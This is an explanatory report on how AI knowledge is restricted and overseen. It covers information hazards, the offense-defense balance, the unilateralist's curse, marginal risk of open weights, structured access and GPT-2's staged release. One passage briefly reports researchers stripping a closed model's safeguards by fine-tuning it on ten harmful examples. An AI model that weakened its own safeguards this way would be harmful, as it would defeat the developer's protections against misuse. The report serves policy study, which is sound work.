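# Restricting dangerous AI knowledge while keeping transparency, accountability and public consultation

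## What is restricted, and what the public is owed

Some knowledge about artificial intelligence could help people do serious harm. A research paper may contain a method that an attacker can copy, and a trained model may help someone break into a computer network or plan a dangerous biology experiment. Companies and governments therefore withhold some of this knowledge or share it only with people they have vetted. As a result, legislators, courts, journalists and the people who would suffer from a mistake lose the material they need to judge those companies and governments.

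Both concerns appear in the Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of ten ethical principles for developers, companies and politicians. Under principle 8.2, when misuse of an AI system is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety, "it is prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination to its algorithm". Principle 5.10 reads: "Artificial intelligence research should remain open and accessible to all."

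Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, described how the two principles conflict but offered no rule for when to publish. They suspected that people who disagree about openness mostly hold different beliefs about the world: whether misuse or concentrated control is the bigger danger, whether withholding research achieves much when a rival may release it anyway, and whether far more dangerous systems are coming soon.

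The full text of the Declaration narrows the conflict. Whittlestone and Ovadya's quotation of principle 8.2 stops before the words "to its algorithm", so the principle seems to cover all kinds of research. Under principle 5.3, public authorities and stakeholders must always have access to an algorithm's code to verify it, and 8.3 also gives them access to safety tests. Principle 5.5 asks public bodies to let everyone see the code of the algorithms they use for decisions, except where misuse carries a high risk of serious danger. The drafters apparently intended overseers to have access to knowledge that is withheld from the public.

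The principles have no order of priority, however, and do not define which authorities and stakeholders are "relevant". Under Principle 8.5, institutions in dangerous sectors should share the flaws they discover with the public worldwide, which could help attackers if the flaw is a security hole. Because Principle 8.2 has a condition of high probability, a literal reading excludes unlikely misuse even if it could kill thousands.

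### Five kinds of AI knowledge

Whittlestone and Ovadya break the release of AI research down into what is released, when, and to whom. At least five kinds of things can be released, and they differ a good deal in what an attacker or an overseer can do with them.

| Kind of knowledge | What an attacker could gain | What an overseer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Research findings and algorithms | A method to copy, or the news that something is possible | A chance to repeat the work and find its mistakes |
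| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | A private copy to run and alter, which the developer can neither watch nor take back | The fullest inspection, including of the model's inner workings |
| Use of a model | Help with an attack, until the provider notices | First-hand evidence of what the model does and refuses to do |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | A guide to which model helps with what, and to safeguards that fail | Evidence for or against the developer's safety claims |
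| Rules and decisions about withholding | Usually very little | A standard for judging every other refusal |

A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. It keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send requests to the model, which is called structured access. The developer can then log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. These controls no longer work once the weights are public.

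Simply using a language model can still be dangerous. In the experiments behind *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in bioscience performed at or above expert level with the help of language models. The authors knew that this result could attract people who wanted to misuse the models, but they published it as overall figures without operational detail. They argued that withholding it would have kept the biosecurity community from seeing that a lack of expertise no longer held novices back as it once did. Researchers who want to publish are not neutral judges of the risk, but the case does show that a conclusion useful to overseers can be published without the operational detail that would help attackers.

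Test results are harder to separate into what can be published and what should be restricted. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that outside evaluators who see a company's internal tests can interpret their own findings better and check the company's safety claims, but that sharing the tests creates information-security risks and takes work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on measuring dangerous abilities as a shared interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system may be too sensitive to share. Regulators can use a test score to judge how worried to be, but the prompts used to get that score may work just as well for criminals.

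Some people who accept the security argument still want results published. According to reports in June 2026, the US government had told its model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its findings. In a letter, Senator Budd conceded that foreign theft and sabotage were real threats but asked the White House to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote that open findings help later researchers and that the center's earlier reports had alerted businesses to security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

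Unlike the dangerous knowledge itself, the rules for withholding it rarely help anyone carry out an attack. These rules cover who decides, what triggers a restriction, who gets an exemption and how to appeal. Many companies already publish a framework for handling severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these frameworks, partly on whether a company publishes its risk models, meaning its account of how harm could come about, with the dangerous parts removed. One developer scored only 25% on that criterion.

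There are exceptions, because a developer that knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them, and a detailed list of feared attack routes could give attackers ideas. The US government goes much further, withholding even the seven-page framework under which agencies review advanced models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government's legal grounds include the exemption for classified information. Outsiders cannot tell whether that exemption applies to all seven pages or only a few lines.

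### Accountability, transparency and consultation

People who object to secrecy usually ask for accountability, and they use the word loosely. The Utrecht scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gave it a stricter meaning. He defined it as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify some conduct, and a forum, which can hold the actor to it. The relationship has three steps:

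1. The actor informs the forum about its conduct.
2. The forum asks questions and passes judgement.
3. The actor may face consequences.

Bovens groups judgement with consequences, while *An Interactionist View of Accountability* separates them, as this report does. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only giving out information. They can be as formal as a fine or as informal as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only expose mismanagement still counts as a forum if a parliament can act on the report.

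A forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or an interest group. Each wants different information and judges by different criteria, so a disclosure that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a court. Bovens doubted that interest groups and citizens' panels are often full forums, because many of them cannot judge or punish.

He was writing about public bodies, chiefly those of the European Union, and his model needs some adjustment for a private AI company, which has no minister to answer for it in parliament. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) considers letting customers act as the forum instead, by refusing to deal with a developer that performs badly or explains too little. That may discipline a maker of office software, but it does much less about dangerous knowledge, because the victims of an attack may never have been the developer's customers.

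Transparency is only the first step toward accountability, because a company can publish every test result and still answer to nobody. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls transparency a prerequisite of accountability, and the 2024 figures it cites show that major developers provided little of it. They scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

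Accountability can also work without general publicity. A judge can read a document that the public never sees, question the company about it and impose a penalty. The information has to reach a forum with power, but that forum may be small. Secrecy does make it harder to hold the forum itself to account. Bovens describes a chain in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. Voters cannot judge how well their representatives supervised something the public has never heard of.

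This is also why the rules matter more than their small security value suggests. *LAAF* (2026), which adapts Bovens's model to applications that run on language models, adds the standards for judging conduct as a necessary element of the accountability relationship. Without those standards, a forum that has the facts can ask questions but has no basis for judging the conduct.

In a consultation, people give their views before a decision, and the decision-maker may be free to ignore them. Bovens distinguishes consultation from accountability, which examines past conduct and can lead to consequences. The Montréal Declaration came out of consultation. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes more than a year of work with citizens, experts, industry and civil society, and Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on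 Responsible AI* reports 15 workshops with over 500 participants. The participants helped shape the principles but gained no power to hold anyone accountable for breaking them.

A California bill shows how transparency, consultation and accountability fit together. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026) describes Senate Bill 813, under which the state would designate independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. The legislature published each version of the text, and this transparency made consultation possible. Consumer advocates read a provision on liability and objected to it, and legislators removed it before any final vote. The members' votes are on record, so voters can hold them accountable for the result.

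### Who has a stake

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests a decision affects, including people who have no part in making it. The main stakeholders in restricting AI knowledge are researchers, cyber defenders, smaller developers, people exposed to an attack, workers, other countries, legislators and the general public. Their interests conflict, sometimes within one group.

People who could be harmed by an attack have the strongest claim to restriction, but they probably have the least influence over the decision. Nobody can identify them in advance. A patient will never learn that an unpublished method would have made a break-in at their hospital possible, so the people who benefit from secrecy seldom defend it.

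They also depend on cyber defenders, who need the same tools that attackers want. In a May letter, the Office of Representative Latta (2026) warned that AI systems could find and exploit software flaws at a scale that existing processes could not handle, and asked the White House to widen controlled access for trusted defenders. Releasing these tools too widely or too narrowly can leave the hospital exposed. When knowledge stays closed, researchers also can't check a result or build on it. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that restriction may leave control over AI advances with a few wealthy research groups and nations.

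Much of what is known about how secrecy harms other groups comes from a lawsuit over the unpublished US framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains the lawsuit from the perspective of the plaintiff, a nonprofit. Becker wrote his statement for that case. He and the other witnesses supported the plaintiff, so their accounts are good evidence of the harm secrecy does but provide no evidence about what it prevents.

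Arthur Rothrock, who runs a small legal-software company, recounts in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) how his firm lost access to the model it was building with for 18 days in June 2026, after a government order that gave no criteria. He does not oppose careful review, but he argues that a business can plan around strict rules if it can read them. He cannot tell whether to take engineers off his product to build a backup system, because he does not know what would trigger another shutdown. Firms inside the scheme may know, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the framework's preview.

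Restrictions also affect workers. Every developer on Rothrock's staff except Rothrock himself is based in Canada, and the June order barred all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. He is now making staffing decisions without knowing whether the current rules do the same. Becker, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, says constituents ask him whether such a shutdown could happen again, and he cannot fully answer.

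Other countries have even less standing, because their governments cannot summon the officials who wrote the framework and their citizens cannot vote those officials out. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Legislators are both an affected party and a forum for accountability. Becker's colleagues were weighing a bill on AI safety standards while none of them could read the federal framework on what seemed to be the same subject. Federal officials were reportedly suggesting that federal policy might override state AI laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats in Congress were still pressing the White House for answers in October.

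The public learns about most of this through the press. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press, says reporters cannot compare officials' statements with a text that the participating companies have seen. He would like to investigate whether insiders or political donors got better access. He does not allege that they did, but says journalists have no way to find out.

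## When publishing AI knowledge raises risk and when it lowers it

A published AI result can reach attackers and defenders at the same time. Whether publishing it makes people safer depends on what each group can do with it and whether attackers would soon have had it anyway. Researchers can estimate this only roughly before they publish.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave the name "information hazard" to a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the danger lies in the details. An idea hazard can exist without details. For example, once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb is possible, others know that the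 effort can succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger that is already public, because the warning narrows an attacker's search among countless possible methods.

Secrecy can draw attention too. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom recalls that the British government's attempt to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* turned a dull book into a bestseller. A company that announces it is withholding a model because it is too dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, still reveals the idea even though it withholds the data.

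Six years later, Bostrom applied this kind of thinking to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected more openness to do good in the near term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He worried about its effect late in a race to build AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders will be close together. Suppose making such a system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer with a long lead can take those months, while one with close rivals may lose the lead to somebody less careful. A safety measure that makes the system slower carries the same risk.

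A close race also makes it less likely that one small group keeps the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom counted this in favour of openness but still leaned towards thinking that a closer race is bad for humanity's long-term survival. He called his whole analysis preliminary.

People often summarise his paper as a division between technical and strategic information, using labels from *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), a commentary on an early version. Technical information covers papers, data and code, while strategic information covers goals, forecasts and matters such as who sits on an ethics board. On Krakovna's reading, strategic openness helps in both the short and the long run, but technical openness helps at first and may do harm later.

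Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was clearly good as long as it gave away little else, and openness about goals and governance was generally welcome. He thought openness about what a system can do had mixed effects, because it lets governments and the public prepare but may also speed up the AI race.

Most of what a parliament or a court needs to know is strategic in this sense, including what a developer intends, what rules it follows and who can overrule it. The unpublished US framework for reviewing models is probably mostly strategic too. Results of tests for dangerous abilities are only partly strategic, since they also show rivals what is achievable.

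### Who gains more from a publication

Neither of Bostrom's papers gives a procedure for judging a particular result. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives one, but only for judging whether publishing the result increases or reduces deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe look at attackers and defenders separately.

On the attackers' side, the first factor in the model is whether they would get the knowledge anyway. The more likely they are to discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers, the less harm publication does. Researchers often also justify publishing by saying that another group is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude that argument. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, because if five groups each publish on the grounds that the other four will, together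 they create the situation they cite.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow the research, how much work remains, and whether they can use defensive knowledge to attack, for example by learning from a detector's design how to evade it. The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new insight helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker ones, and model weights help anyone who could not pay for the training.

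Language models have probably widened this zone since 2020, as the 2026 experiments with novices in biology suggest. Many more people may now be able to misuse a paper that only a specialist could have misused before.

Defenders gain little from a warning about a danger they already know. They gain more if publication brings many new people to work on a fix, provided a fix is possible. Some weaknesses can be removed with a small change, while others are part of how a system works. The fix then has to reach every affected system. A website's owner can repair it for all visitors at once. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

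Where there is no good defence, publication mostly helps attackers. The plans for a uranium centrifuge do not help anyone build a better bunker.

The model explains why computer security researchers usually favour disclosing software flaws, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers adopted this practice too quickly.

| | A flaw in a program | AI that imitates a person's voice |
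|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some could rebuild a published method, but few could have invented it |
| Is there a fix? | Usually, often within weeks | Detection may work in theory, but false alarms and evasion limit it |
| Does the fix spread easily? | Yes, through automatic updates | No, since it may mean monitoring calls or teaching people to distrust voices |

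AI imitates people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited employees' habit of recognising their boss by voice, which is useful and hard to give up.

Publishing a model so that others can build detectors helps less than it seems, because attackers can also use the detectors. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that articles that got past a detector were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them. Publishing also helps less when the main defenders are large technology companies, which could have discovered the method themselves.

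Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out accidents, economic benefits and the oversight that openness allows, so their result is one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

The contrast with computer security has also become less sharp, because much of the concern in 2026 is about models that find flaws in software, which can be patched. The difficulty is the volume of flaws, which Representative Latta's office warned about. Even if every flaw can be fixed, the fixes may arrive too late.

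### One holder can decide for everyone

Even a careful assessment may not settle what happens, because several groups often hold the same knowledge and each makes its own assessment. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed what follows. If each of *n* holders independently publishes with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

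1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose ten laboratories hold a result whose publication would do more harm than good. Each wants only the common good, but has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the result as safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Because the most optimistic laboratory can publish without the others' agreement, the result has about a 65% chance of becoming public.

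The formula assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistakes, so the true chance is between 10% and 65%.

Requiring agreement changes the outcome a lot, but the details of the rule matter. The table also covers the opposite case, in which a finding would do more good than harm but each laboratory has a 10% chance of misjudging it as dangerous.

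| Rule | Chance that a harmful result comes out | Chance that a beneficial result comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory may publish | 65% | Almost 100% |
| Six of the ten must agree | About 0.015% | 99.8% |
| All ten must agree | One in ten billion | 35% |

A majority vote does well in both columns. Requiring unanimity reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic laboratory decides and most of the useful results go unpublished. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A publication that needs approval from a company's lawyers, its security staff and a government agency faces several such vetoes.

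Holders of dangerous information who cannot talk to each other can still be more cautious by imagining how the others would vote, or by demanding a larger expected benefit before acting alone. Talking is better when possible, but sometimes the discussion itself would spread the information.

Counting only the laboratories that could publish tilts the vote towards publication, because it leaves out those that judged the research too dangerous to start. Bostrom and colleagues mention the possibility of including everyone the decision would affect, which would turn a vote among experts into something closer to public consultation, but they leave open the question of who should vote.

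The principle of conformity proposed by Bostrom and colleagues can count against whistleblowers, even when a leak seems justified. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the officials with access to them presumably thought he should not have. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved history. They suggest that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders.

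An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes the objection further, arguing that social pressure, punishment and the difficulty of doing anything new already hold people back too much, and that a rule of conformity would worsen this bias. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution.

A reader commenting under the essay seems to make the better point. The curse rests on the assumption that everyone is judging the common good, but many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed, so their silence was poor evidence that the leak was dangerous. The argument for deferring to others who hold the same information is therefore strong when the information is a method of attack, and much weaker when it is evidence of their own misconduct.

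### The case against restriction

Opponents of restriction often start by asking how much a release adds to what attackers can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk. They had in mind open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and they broke the assessment into six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
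2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this does not make the studies wrong. An open model's risk can also be compared with a closed model's, and that comparison should account for how well the closed model's safeguards work in practice.

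The method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had long-established tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open models, many of which ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, had already produced vast numbers of these images.

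Their judgement about software dates from early 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption looks much less safe after the warnings of 2026. Their view of biological risk is also dated. They cited two studies in which language models gave little more help than an internet search, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that general-purpose systems can supply detailed laboratory instructions and help when an experiment goes wrong.

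A deeper problem is the choice of baseline. If each developer compares its new model with the best one already available, every step can look small even when the steps add up to a large gain for attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this kind of comparison when they ask what the whole field should do. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one company's restraint can achieve today, but a government choosing a rule for all companies needs to compare a world with the rule to a world without it.

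Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The benefits they list include research and outside scrutiny, since journalists and auditors can examine a downloaded model without the developer's permission. But a model's weights alone do not reveal its training data or what happens once people use it.

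Another objection is that restricting AI models concentrates power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer, will never do harm. Rules that demand such a guarantee therefore keep the full model inside a few companies, while other people can use it only through a restricted service. If AI becomes very powerful, he argued, those companies will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. He also expected ambitious people to try to take over the companies and criminals to try to steal the weights.

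Howard would regulate harmful uses and hold the users liable, while leaving developers free to build and share models. He expects that many defenders with full access to the models would protect society better than a few employees of a for-profit company. Liability works well against a hospital that installs an unreliable diagnostic system, but it is a poor deterrent to an attacker nobody can identify, and it cannot compensate the people an attack kills.

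His concern about power is still valid despite that criticism, but opening the weights addresses only part of it. Bostrom pointed out that when everyone has the same algorithms, computing power determines who leads. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply computing and specialised chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%.

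Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees this as a reason to keep open-weight models available. Countries that cannot train their own models can download one and adapt it. If rich countries restrict such models and offer no supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services or providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. The authorities would then know less about how people use AI, and the risk might not fall.

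The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show people getting around restrictions on chips and office software, but not how many would-be attackers a limit on open weights would stop.

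Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable. He describes an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. But they did this through OpenAI's own service, which OpenAI can change or close, while the developer of an open-weight model has no such control. Gomes supports openness only with conditions. He wants controls built into the chips that run the models, and an international body that would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

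### Why some scientists no longer accept unconditional openness

Science has a stronger tradition of openness than industry, but some researchers now want exceptions to it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that "unconditional scientific transparency may no longer be viable". They were discussing AI systems that propose hypotheses, plan experiments and run them with little human help.

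Making a dangerous pathogen used to require years of training and practical skills that nobody had written down. An AI system connected to an automated laboratory could let someone make one without either. Tomašev and colleagues think that for some risks, especially biological ones, wide access may help attackers more than defenders, and that dangerous information may be impossible to recall once it has spread. They propose structured access, in which identified researchers at trusted institutions use such systems through monitored services.

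All seven of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which could itself provide such a service, so they have an interest in this solution. They do acknowledge that restriction concentrates power and that wide access might speed up the discovery of countermeasures. Their conclusion is also stronger than their summary of the evidence. Citing studies from 2023 and 2024, they say general language models add only marginally to biological risk, and they place the greater danger in specialised tools and automation.

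*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls for narrower restrictions, with proportionate controls on "exceptionally dangerous procedural information" and protection for beneficial openness. Such a rule would leave most of science unrestricted, and a journal could apply it by publishing a finding without the steps of the protocol.

The 2026 papers thus agree more than their titles suggest. Gomes accepts safeguards on open models, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that scientists need wide access. They differ over whether to put the control in the chips that run a freely available model or in a service run by a company that keeps the model to itself.

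### How long secrecy lasts

The value of withholding a model depends on how soon somebody else will release one as good. In December 2026 the best open-weight models come from China and trail the strongest closed models by some months. The gap is larger if one counts unreleased models. Hardware limits have not stopped rivals from catching up. Gomes recounts that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, despite severe restrictions on the chips it could buy, released an open-weight model that it said rivalled the leading closed ones.

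A lead can also be hard to extend. Bostrom suggested in 2011 that information about weapons may leak faster as the gap between rivals grows, so that a country cannot secretly stay much more than one generation ahead of its enemy. If the same is true of AI, a company that moves faster may speed up its rivals without extending its lead.

An invented example shows how delaying publication by some months can reduce harm. A company has a model that is very good at breaking into hospital networks. If criminals had the weights, they would carry out ten extra break-ins a month until hospitals finished their repairs, which take twelve months. Publishing at once would lead to 120 extra break-ins. If the company withholds the weights, criminals must wait for an equally good open-weight model, while vetted defenders use the company's model to start the repairs. However, the few outside researchers the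 company admits find only one serious fault in the model each month, when outside researchers would find three if the weights were public.

| Months until an equal open model appears | Break-ins avoided if repairs go at full speed | Break-ins avoided if repairs go at half speed | Faults not yet found because outsiders lack the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 24 |

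Delaying the open model prevents break-ins only to the extent that people do defensive work in the meantime. With a six-month gap and repairs at full speed, hospitals have finished half their repairs when the open model arrives, and 60 break-ins follow instead of 120. If the company gives so few defenders access that repairs go at half speed, 90 follow. If nobody repairs anything, all 120 still happen, six months later.

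The security benefit stops growing once an equal open model is available, but undiscovered faults increase by two a month for as long as the company keeps outsiders from examining its own model. Some of those faults could be serious, such as a safeguard that fails unnoticed. The developer may well miss them because, according to Bostrom, it is easier to deceive oneself about a system's safety than about its abilities, which are tested more often. A restriction of this kind should therefore probably have an end date, or at least a review when a comparable open model appears.

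The example leaves out theft, which would shorten the gap for criminals but not for honest researchers. It also assumes that publishing would not help rivals build their next model sooner. If it would, immediate publication would also tighten the race, which was Bostrom's worry.

### What the dispute turns on

The case for restriction is strongest when attackers could not soon get the knowledge elsewhere and defenders can use the delay. A model that finds software flaws may meet both conditions for a few months, during which defenders can repair the flaws. Knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen is different, because defenders may have no similar repair to make. One company's delay then only postpones the danger, and lasting protection requires nearly everyone who has the knowledge to keep it secret. That is unlikely unless they are few or bound by a common rule, because any one of them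 could publish it alone (the "unilateralist's curse").

The openness lost by withholding a model's weights depends on what overseers need. If they can check the developer's claims through a monitored service, the developer can keep the weights private and still face serious scrutiny. If they need to study the model's inner workings, or cannot trust the developer to choose its own inspectors, withholding the weights reduces openness much more.

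The remaining disagreement is about which mistake would be harder to undo. A company that withholds a model's weights can always publish them later, but nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copied them. This favours caution when the evidence is unclear. Howard replies that the concentration of power may be just as permanent, because the few who control the most capable models would have the means to keep that control. People who think a catastrophic attack is more likely than such a monopoly will therefore accept much more secrecy than people who fear the monopoly more.

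## How companies withhold models and research

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to withhold, although the US government became more involved in 2026. The table lists the companies' methods from least to most restrictive.

| Method | Who decides, and on what grounds | What outsiders still learn | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying or blocking a paper | Research managers, weighing risk and competition | The finding, later or never | Another laboratory publishes it first |
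| Leaving methods out of a report | The developer, on the same grounds | Test scores and known dangers | Rivals work out the method, while independent researchers cannot check it |
| Staged release | The developer, watching for misuse after each stage | How the weaker versions behave | Someone else rebuilds the strongest version |
| Structured access | The developer, request by request | What the model does, but not how it works inside | Fake accounts and resale |
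| Tiered access | The developer, judging each applicant's identity, purpose and security | What vetted users choose or are free to report | A partner's weak security, or unfair vetting |
| No release | The company's executives | Whatever the company announces | Theft, or harm that the model does inside the company |

### Papers that come late or leave things out

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues first. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or make its Gemini model look worse than rivals. Someone close to the company said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

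Both reasons are more about business than security. Blocking unflattering papers probably harms the public more than blocking papers on useful methods. A rival may soon discover the same method, but if outsiders cannot inspect a model, only the company's own staff can write about its faults.

A company can also publish on time but leave out how it made the model. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test scores and described risks but omitted the model's size, the hardware, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models, but did not say which reason applied to which omission.

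By 2026 companies were publishing the work of models they had not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased research version of Claude. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, but outsiders can't check claims about the model's safety that way.

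Companies sometimes publish safety documents after releasing a model. CyberScoop reported that when OpenAI gave vetted users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, it promised to publish a more detailed system card later. A system card describes a model's tests and risks.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It first acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The fullest account is Shevlane's doctoral study, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

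OpenAI's staff had tried out the model while it was still in training. A senior member of staff told Shevlane that people had urged him not to release it before the US elections of November 2018. Some weeks later he used it to generate fake news about Brexit, and the samples he posted alarmed his colleagues.

OpenAI had other motives besides fear of misuse. The same man said that withholding the model was partly symbolic, because OpenAI expected much riskier models within a few years and wanted researchers to change their habits first. The staff had also read a Google blog post about generating long, realistic articles. They expected other laboratories to release similar models in the usual way and wanted to shape the discussion before that happened.

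OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion weights. On 14 February 2019 it published the smallest, along with a paper and some code. It first described the plan as a staged release in May, saying this was meant to give people time to study each version before the next. It released the second model that month, the third in August and the largest in November.

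Many researchers thought the danger of GPT-2 was hype. One joked on Twitter that because the model had beaten the previous best by 0.8 points on a standard test of word prediction, "it's dangerous now." Shevlane thinks this reaction was almost unavoidable. A laboratory that develops a powerful new ability gets scientific credit as well as responsibility for the risk, so warning about the risk also sounds like claiming the credit. University researchers already resented the attention that company laboratories received.

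The focus on what was new about GPT-2 also narrowed the discussion. GPT-2 wrote far better than earlier models, so OpenAI warned about fake text. Language models can also help governments monitor what people write, but earlier models were about as good at that, so withholding GPT-2 would have done little to prevent it.

Other researchers objected that they could have helped study the dangers if OpenAI had let them use the full model. OpenAI mostly relied on its own monitoring for misuse, although it shared the larger versions with research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. In November it reported that readers found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the third model's, that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and that the best detector caught about 95% of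 GPT-2's output. It also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By then others had built their own versions of the largest model. An undergraduate announced his in June but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two young researchers from Brown University published a copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Shevlane argues that AI research is spread across too many organisations for this kind of restraint to last. In 2020 one leading conference accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and any of the better-equipped ones could have reproduced the model.

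The nine months without visible misuse could mean that the precaution worked or that OpenAI had overestimated the danger. OpenAI did learn that it could delay a model only for as long as others found it too expensive or too difficult to copy.

### Access through a service

In 2020, OpenAI dropped the idea of releasing weights in stages and offered GPT-3 only through an online service. Shevlane considers this the most radical break with academic publishing among the cases he studied, because it gave OpenAI the most control over how people used its work. Outside researchers could test GPT-3's output, but OpenAI decided how much of the model they could examine.

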